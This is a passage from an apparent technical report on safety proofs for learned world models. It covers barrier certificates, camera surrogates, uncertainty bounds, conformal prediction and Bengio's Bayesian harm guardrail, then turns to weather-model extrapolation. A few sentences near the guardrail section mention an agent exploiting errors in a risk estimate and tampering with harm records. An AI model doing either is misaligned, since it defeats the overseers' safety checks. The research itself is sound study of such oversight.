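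One remedy is to divide the starting states into smaller boxes, but this requires more runs. Another is to bound several steps together as a single function. This preserves the relations, but the function gets longer with each step.

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. For a car that brakes fully at 8 m/s², a crash is unavoidable if the gap is less than v²/16, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s. A verifier that has computed this danger zone only needs to follow the car until it starts to brake. If the car is then 28 to 30 metres away and moving at 20 m/s, it is outside the zone, and the verifier can skip the 25 steps of braking.

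### Barrier certificates for learned dynamics

A barrier certificate avoids following the system step by step. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, define it as a function that assigns a number to each state and separates the unsafe states from all the reachable ones. The braking car has a simple one:

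B = v²/16 − gap.

B is the car's stopping distance minus the distance it has left. It is positive in any collision where the car is still moving. During full braking B stays constant, because both distances shrink by the same amount. A car that starts braking fully 30 metres away at 20 m/s has B = −5 and keeps that value, so it cannot collide. Checking once how B changes replaces calculating every later step.

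Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, applied this idea to systems whose dynamics are a neural network. In their model, the next state is the network's output plus random noise with a known distribution. Because of the noise, safety can only be a matter of probability, and the barrier function has to meet four conditions:

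- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≤ η for every starting state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
- From any safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + β.

The system then stays safe for N steps with probability at least

1 − (η + βN).

To see why, suppose that a run stays in the first unsafe state it reaches. The expected value of B is at most η at the start and rises by at most β per step, so after N steps it is at most η + βN. Since B is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability that B is then at least 1 is also at most η + βN. B is at least 1 in every run that has become unsafe, so the probability that a run becomes unsafe within N steps is at most η + βN.

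Only the last condition involves the network. Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe states into regions and use linear relaxation to bound the network's output in each region between two linear functions. They then require the condition to hold for every output between these functions, so the resulting problem no longer contains the network itself. Standard optimisation software can search for B among polynomials that are sums of squares, which are never negative.

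The ten networks tested had up to five hidden layers, or up to 512 neurons in a layer. For a pendulum model with a single layer of 64 neurons and 120 regions, the guaranteed probability of staying safe was 0.995 with linear bounds and only 0.468 with intervals. β was 0.005 in that example, so each further step lowers the guaranteed probability by half a percentage point, and the same barrier would guarantee only about 0.5 over 100 steps.

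Larger models did worse. With five layers of 64 neurons and 1,920 regions, the pendulum's guarantee was 0.492. For a pole balanced on a cart, with four state variables, going from 960 regions to 3,840 raised the guarantee from 0.375 to 0.599 and the computing time from 18 minutes to almost four hours. For a wheeled robot with five variables, the method could guarantee nothing. A low figure may reflect loose bounds rather than a dangerous system. When Mazouz and colleagues added a controller that corrects the system only in the troublesome regions, the guarantee with linear bounds reached 0.95 for all but two of the model-and-grid combinations that had fallen short.

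Later work aims to reduce different parts of this computation. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) replaces the single polynomial with a piecewise function and finds it together with a safe controller by linear programming, a kind of optimisation that takes much less computation.

The barrier can also be a neural network. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, trained one in a loop in which a learner proposes a barrier and a verifier either proves it valid or returns a counterexample for the next round of training. The verifier limited the size of the network. According to *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022), exact methods could check only networks of 20 to 30 neurons in two or three layers. The 2026 competition included 12 problems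 about neural safety certificates with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, each covering a whole bounded state space of two to six variables, and three tools solved all of them. Kranzlmüller and colleagues train without the loop. Their training penalty measures violations of the barrier conditions over whole sets of states instead of at sample points, so a penalty of exactly zero proves the barrier valid.

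The check is easier for systems that preserve order. In a water tank, for example, starting with more water never leads to less water later, and if one level is dangerously high, so is every level above it. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that such a system is safe exactly when a barrier with the same ordering exists. The check then reduces to the boundaries of finitely many cells. The method can learn the barrier by querying a black-box simulator, but someone still has to establish that the system preserves order.

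All these proofs treat the model's state as the system's state. If the model uses latent variables, a barrier for those variables has to carry over to the real system. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot controllers, describes a sufficient condition for this, which is that the latent and true dynamics approximately match when translated into each other. This is close to the readout condition that Peper and colleagues set for readable models. *Pixels to Proofs* propagates sets of states through latent dynamics, but its error allowance comes from recorded data, so its guarantee is only probabilistic. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) obtains a sound guarantee for the original system by restricting the functions its encoder can represent and assuming that the full state is observable.

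### Learned cameras and hand-written brakes

The most ambitious closed-loop proofs so far use a network for only one part of the world model, the camera. Many controllers act on camera images, and there is no equation for computing the image from, say, a car's position. Researchers therefore train a surrogate, a network that generates an image from the state. The verifier can then chain the surrogate, the controller and the equations of motion.

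Katz, Corso and colleagues took this approach in 2022 for an aircraft that has to stay on the runway while taxiing. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The GAN produced images of 8 by 16 pixels from the aircraft's position and heading, according to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). It also took random numbers as input to account for differences between images taken in the same state. To make the proof feasible, Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN and divided the starting states into 128 × 128 cells.

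Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) then introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 100 × 100 cells. In the grayscale version, their verifier was inconclusive for 38% of the cells. They reported no result for the colour version at its full rate of 20 images a second.

The GAN's random inputs are a large part of the difficulty, because a verifier has to allow for every value in their range and nobody knows which range corresponds to real conditions such as an ordinary afternoon. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove these inputs in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so each state produces exactly one image. They also train the surrogate to produce images that lead the controller to the same actions as the real ones, giving less weight to background that doesn't affect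 the controller. On four control tasks, the resulting bounds on how well the system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

Geng and colleagues also choose how to split an unresolved cell based on why it is unresolved. If the cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, the verifier should split it along the border between them. If all its states are safe but the bounds are too loose to prove it, the best split is along the variable that most changes the controller's actions. On the cart-pole task, splitting this way reduced the unresolved share from 21.9% to 8.2% for the same computing budget. But because each state has only one image, the proof doesn't cover changes in lighting.

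Akinwande and colleagues restore the variation in a form that people can interpret. Their surrogate takes the state and a physical quantity, which in the colour version of the braking problem is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. It has about 29,000 parameters and produces 32 by 32 pixel images. On held-out images, it was more accurate than the GAN for the same task, which has 130 times as many parameters. The verifier allows the sun's height to jump at every step, which is unrealistic but conservative.

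The starting states range from 0 to 60 metres and from 0 to 30 m/s, so each of the 10,000 cells covers 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. For each cell, the procedure first simulates 5,000 random runs. If one of them ends in a collision, the cell counts as unsafe. Otherwise the procedure tries forward reachability with ever finer splits, then an analysis of several steps at once, and finally backward reachability from the collision. Each run can last up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds.

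| Version and surrogate | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, GAN, Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale, same GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new surrogate, Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The grayscale result is complete. Backward reachability produced 3,774 of the proofs, more than any other method. The large number of unsafe cells is weak evidence against the controller, because the car could not stop in time from about 32% of these starting states even if it braked fully from the start. In the colour version, the procedure had not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, since the last fifth of the grayscale cells took more than 80% of the time.

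Attention layers again took far more computation to verify. The controller includes a network that estimates the distance to the obstacle from the image. With a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, the verifier proved 120 cells safe in 10 GPU-hours. It proved 55 cells with an attention network of similar size, and only 10 cells with one as large as the attention network in Cai and colleagues' original benchmark. But the largest network was the most accurate of the three, with an average error of 17 centimetres against 38 for the other two. For now, a team that wants a complete proof may have to accept a controller that estimates distances less accurately.

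Only the camera images are learned in this work. The car's motion follows two hand-written equations, in which the deceleration is 2.53 m/s² plus up to 5.40 m/s² for the brakes. The maximum, 7.93 m/s², is almost exactly the 8 m/s² of the dry-road example. The proof assumes these numbers are exact and allows no range for friction, so it does not cover icy roads. A range would be easy to add to the equations, but it would widen the bounds and probably leave more cells unresolved.

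The learned part has no comparable number to widen. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their surrogate on images from a driving simulator, and they say that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces. Its accuracy is an average over held-out images, while the proof requires the controller to respond safely to every image the real camera could take. The colour proof covers different heights of the sun but no rain. The grayscale proof covers four random inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody knows which real conditions those include.

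## Can a learned model bound its own error?

A proof that relies on a learned world model needs a limit on the model's error, which is d in the earlier formula for how errors grow. If people know the true equations, they can find d by substituting the model's output into them. But learned world models are usually used where nobody knows the equations, so d has to come from data. Many learned models give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, but that estimate can be used as d only under certain assumptions about the world, which differ greatly between methods.

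### Uncertainty, calibration and bounds

A car's braking deceleration varies from stop to stop, even on the same road. This random variation is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data doesn't reduce it. If a braking model is fitted only to summer data, its predictions for ice also have epistemic uncertainty, which winter data could reduce. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, attribute epistemic uncertainty to limited data, uncertain parameters and models of the wrong form.

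A proof can handle randomness with a known distribution, as in the barrier certificates for networks with random noise. Epistemic uncertainty is more dangerous because the recorded data may not reveal it. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to represent this uncertainty explicitly, and warn that many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations.

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its ranges contain the true value as often as stated, so that a 68% range contains it 68% of the time. A calibrated model can still be wrong every time in rare conditions. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 braking tests take place on dry roads and 10 on ice, and that a model always gives 7 to 8 m/s² as its 99% range for deceleration. If every dry test falls within the range and every ice test falls outside it, the model is perfectly calibrated on these tests. A safety proof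 needs a bound that holds in every state the proof covers, or one that fails with a known probability over the whole run.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process fits a function to data and gives two numbers for each input x: a prediction m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. Under suitable assumptions, the true function f satisfies

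|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ b·s(x)

for every x at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the kind of statement a verifier can use. Suppose that b is 3 and the model predicts a deceleration of 7 m/s². On a well-measured road, where s is 0.1, the true value lies between 6.7 and 7.3. On an unfamiliar road, where s is 1.5, it could be as low as 2.5, so a car at 20 m/s must start braking 80 metres before an obstacle.

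Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used this bound to let a controller learn by trial and error without failing. They split f into a known physical model and an unknown error, and fit the Gaussian process to the error. For b they give

b = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ describes the measurement noise and γ is the most that the measurements could reveal about the unknown function. B limits the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. If B = 2, σ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 1%, b is about 3.6. Reducing δ to one in a million raises b only to 4.0, so extra confidence is cheap as long as B is right.

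Their algorithm starts with a controller that is safe in a small region. It also needs a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers v, the system stays in the region and eventually reaches the goal. The algorithm uses b·s(x) to find the highest value v could have after the next step. It checks this value on a grid of states, with a margin for the states in between. It then takes new measurements where the model is least certain but the system can still recover, refits the model and enlarges the region.

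Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, using a physical model that understated the mass and omitted friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. They found the theoretical value of b too cautious for efficient learning, so they set it to 2. They acknowledge that this gives high confidence only at each state separately. A proof needs high confidence at all states together.

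Later work has made such bounds easier to compute and tighter. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) keeps the split between physics and a learned error, but represents the error as a weighted sum of fixed functions to reduce computation. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) reports that two newer bounds gave a substantially higher success rate than an older one in a safe-control benchmark, even with little data.

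### Why nobody knows how smooth the world is

The remaining difficulty is B, because the proof needs an upper limit on the norm and measurements alone don't provide one. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that a finite set of exact measurements gives only a lower limit, which is the norm of the smoothest function that fits them. For example, measurements of a road's grip every 10 metres would be the same with or without a patch of oil between two of them, but the patch makes the grip vary more sharply and so raises its norm.

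Engineering knowledge doesn't supply one either, according to Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. They studied algorithms that tune a controller while trying only settings they calculate to be safe. As far as they knew, every earlier implementation of the best-known family of these algorithms had replaced the theoretical b with a rule of thumb, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. In their simulations, both such rules and a valid formula with too small a B could lead to significant violations of the bounds. Setting B too high makes the algorithm overly cautious (*PACSBO*, 2024).

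Researchers have therefore tried to estimate B from data. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) gives a practical method, which multiplies the lower limit by a safety factor, but describes finding a reliable and reasonably tight upper limit as an open problem. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give an estimate with statistical guarantees and use it to tune a controller on a real pendulum. Wenzel and colleagues measure the function on finer and finer grids, record how the lower limit rises, and extrapolate the curve. Their method has a firmer theoretical basis than earlier extrapolations, but it needs noise-free measurements and a function somewhat smoother than the bound requires. It also can't detect a patch of oil narrower than the spacing of the finest grid.

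Fiedler and colleagues propose using a Lipschitz constant instead, which limits how fast the function can change. Suppose a test finds a deceleration of 7 m/s², accurate to 0.1, and the deceleration changes by at most 0.2 m/s² per metre of road. Five metres further on, it must be between 5.9 and 8.1 m/s². The sharp edge of an oil patch violates this assumption too. But a road engineer can understand and challenge a limit of 0.2 m/s² per metre, whereas hardly anyone could say whether a norm of 2 is reasonable.

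### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Gaussian processes work best with few variables and moderate amounts of data, so most learned world models are neural networks. A common way to estimate uncertainty with neural networks is to train several as a deep ensemble. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an ensemble whose networks share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is the uncertainty estimate. A Bayesian neural network instead assigns probabilities to all possible weights. Computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible for large networks, so practitioners approximate them. One popular approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random neurons over repeated runs and measures how much the output varies.

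The spread of the networks' predictions measures how far they are from each other, which may differ from how far they are from the truth. Five networks trained on dry roads could all predict a braking deceleration of 7.5 m/s² on ice, because nothing in their training made their predictions for ice differ. The theory in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which nobody can check for a model of the physical world.

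*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compares predicted with actual error in a world model of a four-legged robot. Li, Krause and Hutter, who developed the model, train a walking controller inside an ensemble of five networks and penalise actions on which the networks disagree. Singh found that the spread of the networks' predictions ranks errors well. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. But the spread was far too small. If the errors were normally distributed and the spread well calibrated, 68% of errors would be smaller than the spread, but only 16% were after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

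The ensemble's design is part of the cause. The five networks share 89% of their parameters, and at every step each receives the average of all five predictions, so their differences can't accumulate. When Singh ran each network on its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh could also restore coverage to 68% by multiplying the spread by a separate factor for each horizon. But twice the rescaled spread still covered only 84% of errors at 100 steps instead of 95%, because very large errors, the ones that matter for a safety proof, were too common.

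The same networks also estimate chance, and this estimate fails for a simpler reason. During training, each network draws a sample from its predicted distribution, and the training penalises the squared distance between the sample and the true value y. If the distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ².

Whatever μ is, σ = 0 gives the lowest penalty, so training pushes the estimate of randomness towards zero however noisy the robot is. The developers had read the low value as a sign of little randomness in the environment. Singh's results come from one robot, one gait and one small dataset, and Singh did not train a controller to see what harm the errors do. Li, Krause and Hutter never claimed that the spread was a calibrated range.

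Kurniawan and colleagues found a similar problem in networks trained to predict the energy of carbon atoms. They compared four kinds of ensemble with 100 models each. On test data similar to the training data, Monte Carlo dropout looked well calibrated, with an average uncertainty that matched or exceeded the average error. They then stretched and compressed carbon crystals by up to 10%. For diamond, most true energies fell outside the one-standard-deviation range of every kind of ensemble. In stretched diamond, the predicted energy levelled off where the true energy kept rising, yet the uncertainty stayed low. Across their tests, the uncertainty often stopped growing or shrank as the errors grew.

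### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about smoothness or about how the model works. It treats the model as a black box and measures its errors on fresh data, the calibration set. For n errors and an allowed failure rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 errors and an allowance of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the bound is the 990th smallest error. The next error brings the total to 1,000. If every order of these errors is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the ten largest, and the probability of that is 1%.

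This 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. In nearly half of them, the true failure rate would be a little above 1%. Engineers who want 99% confidence that the rate is at most 1% can use the largest error from 459 tests as their bound. It is too low only if all 459 tests miss the worst 1% of cases, which happens with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%.

A proof about 100 steps requires the bound to hold at every step. The probability that it fails at one or more steps is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step (the union bound), so a 1% total, split equally, allows 0.01% per step. Then k is (n + 1) × 0.9999, which is at most n only if n is at least 9,999. The engineers therefore need at least 9,999 recorded runs, and with exactly that many, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

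A better method is to record only the largest error in each run and apply the rule to those errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) describe this approach in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, for a car's predictions of where a pedestrian will walk. With 999 runs, the bound is again the 990th smallest value, and it now holds for the whole run. The minimum needed to get a bound is 99 runs. But a 1% failure rate per run is high for a car, and lowering it to one in a million would take at least 999,999 runs.

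### When the controller changes the data

The counting argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Errors from independent runs under fixed conditions are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when a controller steers into new states or a car changes how people around it behave. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that data on pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car don't apply once the car accelerates. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls such a change *endogenous distribution shift* when the controller causes it.

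The conformal bound can cause the shift, because engineers feed it into the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this is disastrous. The system's position x changes at a rate of −(1 + x)u, where u is the control input, but the model predicts a rate of u, so it gets the direction of the control's effect wrong. The system starts with x between 0 and 1 and is safe while x ≥ 0. In the calibration runs u is always −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model's error stays below 1.34.

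A controller that uses this bound allows for an unexpected downward push of 1.34 and counters it with a large positive u. But a positive u actually pushes x down, so x falls below zero in every run. The error also exceeds 1.34 in every run. The bound was correct for the calibration runs, but the large positive u that the controller used to allow for it caused the failures.

One remedy, adaptive conformal prediction, widens the bound after each miss and narrows it after successes, so that the long-run share of misses approaches the target. This controls only the average over time, so a miss may still come just as the car reaches ice. Other methods give more weight to the calibration cases that the new controller makes more likely, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the quantities this requires are hard to evaluate when there are many variables.

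Robust versions enlarge the error bound before conditions change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) measures changes such as denser traffic or poorer visibility as a statistical distance between the calibration and deployment conditions. Such a guarantee holds only up to some distance, which someone has to know in advance.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit the shift by changing the controller gradually. If r is the present safety margin and q is the conformal bound from runs with that margin, the next margin r′ has to satisfy

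r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the errors can grow when the margin changes. Suppose that a car currently allows a pedestrian to stray 2 metres from the predicted path, and that new runs give a q of 1.4 metres. If κ = 0.25, the car may reduce its margin to 1.52 metres but not to 1.4, because 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 1.52. The developers then collect new runs and repeat the calculation.

This restores a valid guarantee after each update, and the 2025 paper demonstrates it on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter. But the papers' formula requires more than 23,000 runs before each update for a 1% failure rate at 99% confidence. The method also brings back a smoothness assumption, since κ comes from Lipschitz constants of the true system, including the pedestrian, and can grow exponentially with the length of the run. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait for a car at one speed but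 step out in front of a slightly slower one, and no moderate κ covers that decision.

### Bayesian caution over many theories

All these bounds extrapolate from the recorded data, which may contain nothing about ice. A Bayesian model can do better in principle, because it can keep several theories that fit the data equally well but disagree about ice. Each theory starts with a prior weight. Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability the theory gave to the observed data, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

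*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to bound the probability that an action causes harm. It takes the bound from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Averaging the theories' predictions isn't safe because the true theory may be in the minority, and using the most pessimistic theory of all would block almost every action. The paper ranks theories by weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.

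Suppose that a car at 20 m/s plans to brake 35 metres before an obstacle.

| Theory | Weight | Weight as a fraction of the total so far | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 8 m/s² | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Wet road, 6 m/s² | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1% |
| Icy road, 1 m/s² | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100% |

The average probability of a crash is about 2%. With α = 0.05, only the dry and wet roads are plausible, so the bound is 1%. With α = 0.01, ice is plausible too, so the bound is 100% and the guardrail rejects the plan.

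By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound, however long the system runs. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight. When the true theory generates the data, the expected value of this reciprocal never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's weight stays above δ times its prior weight, and therefore above α. Since the total weight is never above 1, the true theory always counts as plausible.

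Unlike conformal prediction, this argument doesn't require exchangeable data, so it still holds when the controller changes what the system observes. But α has to be very small. If ice has a prior weight of 0.1 and δ is 10%, α has to be below 0.01, which rules out the reassuring answer of 1%. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and a δ of 1%, α has to be below about 0.00001.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail with that number of theories, in a game where an agent chooses among ten actions and "explodes" if a reward is too high. The guardrail rejected almost all actions when α was close to 0, and the bound usually underestimated the danger of risky actions when α was large. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging. They also prove a bound for independent data that doesn't depend on α, but it holds only after a finite number of observations that they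 don't specify.

The strongest assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior weight. If the list contains only dry and wet roads, data from an icy road will raise the weight of "wet", and the guardrail will approve braking at 35 metres. Even a complete list doesn't determine what counts as harm. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records, much like the two reporters in the vault example. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering as harm, so the guardrail can block the first attempt.

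This work is part of Bengio's wider Scientist AI programme, which aims to build an AI system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals, and that can veto dangerous actions by other AI systems. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. Nobody can compute exact weights for all theories of a complicated world, so the plan is to train neural networks to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to converge on the true weights with larger networks and more training. But a guardrail needs a limit on the network's current error. Bengio and colleagues list finding such a limit as an open problem, along with excessive caution, the search for the most pessimistic plausible theory, and the risk that an agent learns to exploit mistakes in the risk estimate.

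### Which results can a proof assume?

The Gaussian-process bound can serve as a premise if the certificate lists B among its assumptions, along with the friction range. Where a Lipschitz constant is available, it is a better premise because engineers can judge it. If b is set to 2 because that value worked in simulation, the result is only a warning signal.

A safety proof can use a conformal bound as a premise if the controller is fixed and the conditions match those of the calibration runs. The certificate must state the failure rate, and it no longer holds once the developers change the controller, unless they recalibrate or can justify a value of κ. The failure rate is an average over runs, so it guarantees nothing about icy runs in particular.

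A safety proof can use the Bayesian bound as a premise if it covers a short, complete list of theories whose weights a computer can calculate exactly. Ensemble spread, adaptive conformal prediction and neural approximations of the bound can only serve as warnings that the model may be wrong.

Warnings are still useful while the system runs. In the simplex architecture, a large spread could trigger a switch to the car's simple backup controller. But the spread may stay small on ice, so the proof can't assume that there will be a warning.

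## Do learned models hold up outside their training data?

An AI system that learned to drive in summer will eventually encounter ice. Predicting conditions outside the range of the data is called extrapolation, and people usually expect physical models to do it better than neural networks. Weather forecasting is the best place to test this, because both kinds of model forecast the same days and the weather breaks thousands of local records every year. The results are less one-sided than either side expected, and part of the dispute is about statistics.

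### Why a law can reach further than its data

Suppose engineers measure a car's stopping distance at speeds from 10 to 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 8 m/s². The car needs 6.25 metres to stop at the lowest speed and 25 at the highest. A straight line through these two points is off by at most 1.6 metres between them. At 40 m/s, however, the line predicts 62.5 metres, and the car needs 100. The formula v²/2a gives the correct distance, and the engineers could estimate its only constant, a, from the same measurements. A ReLU network can fail in the same way as the line because it is piecewise linear. Far enough outside its training data, it extrapolates in a straight line even if the true relationship is curved.

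The braking-distance formula extrapolates beyond 20 m/s because the law behind it also holds at higher speeds, but the deceleration constant may change. At 40 m/s the brakes have to absorb four times as much energy as at 20 m/s, and hot brakes grip less. If the deceleration drops to 6 m/s², the car needs 133 metres to stop. On a flooded road the tyres may float, and then the formula no longer applies.

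Physics-based weather models also combine physical laws with fitted constants. They solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid, but the rising air in a thunderstorm is too narrow for the grid to capture, so modellers add approximations tuned to observations. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, point out that approximations which suit most conditions may do worse in extremes. They describe a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, where temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, the physics-based models moved the front too slowly. Learned models predicted its timing and position more accurately, perhaps because they had learned how fast such fronts usually travel, but they predicted too gentle a temperature drop.

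### Ordinary days

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The network takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and then uses that prediction as its next input. Once trained, it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model.

Learned weather models now have better average scores than physics-based ones. Messori and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later model that produces many possible forecasts instead of one, beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that forecast the track, intensity and size of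 tropical cyclones from 2023 to 2025 as well as leading operational models did a day or more later. This gain is about equal to the progress made in the previous decade.

These are averages over days that mostly resemble earlier days, so they don't settle what happens on the others.

### Record-breaking days

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified record-breaking temperatures and wind speeds. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the AI models' training period. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. Over land, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many belong to the same heatwave or storm, because neighbouring cells count separately.

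They compared HRES with three learned models: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Across all days, the learned models were mostly better. On record-breaking days, HRES was better for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length, with the widest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if forecasts for each place could not go far past the most extreme value in the training data. This effect was much weaker in HRES. The pattern was the same in 2018, and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather also did worse than HRES.

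Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected models that forecast a range of outcomes to have the same problem, because those models learn from the same historical data. In October 2026, several groups disputed both claims.

### Why a perfect forecast would also fall short

GraphCast and its rivals train mainly by minimising squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the local record is 39 °C. The best forecast by this standard is also 39 °C. If the high breaks the record, it averages 41 °C, so the forecast is 2 degrees too low on average. If it breaks the record by more than 2 degrees, it is 42 °C, and the forecast is 3 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though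 the forecast uses the exact probabilities.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this in general. Let μ be the mean of the outcome Z, given everything the forecaster knows. Averaged over all outcomes, μ − Z is zero. Keeping only the outcomes above a threshold u throws away the lower ones, so the average of the rest is higher than μ and

E[μ − Z | Z > u] < 0.

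Raising u discards the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so the shortfall can only grow or stay the same. This proof holds for a fixed state of knowledge. Real error curves pool many places and days, so they may not follow this pattern exactly, but growing underprediction alone is not evidence of a ceiling.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, call the comparison unfair because HRES is a single run of a physical model and does not average over possible outcomes. They are right about the soft ceiling, but this difference doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors. If a forecaster picked one of the four temperatures at random instead of giving their mean, the picks would still average 39 °C on days that reach 42 °C. They would fall short by just as much on average, and their squared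 error would be larger. To do better on the selected days, a single run must either contain more information or lean towards extremes.

For heat, HRES does lean that way. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted hits, misses and false alarms in forecasts for 2022, from one to ten days ahead. (Zhongwei Zhang, the first author of the April paper, is one of the authors.) These are their figures for heat records, including Microsoft's Aurora:

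| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

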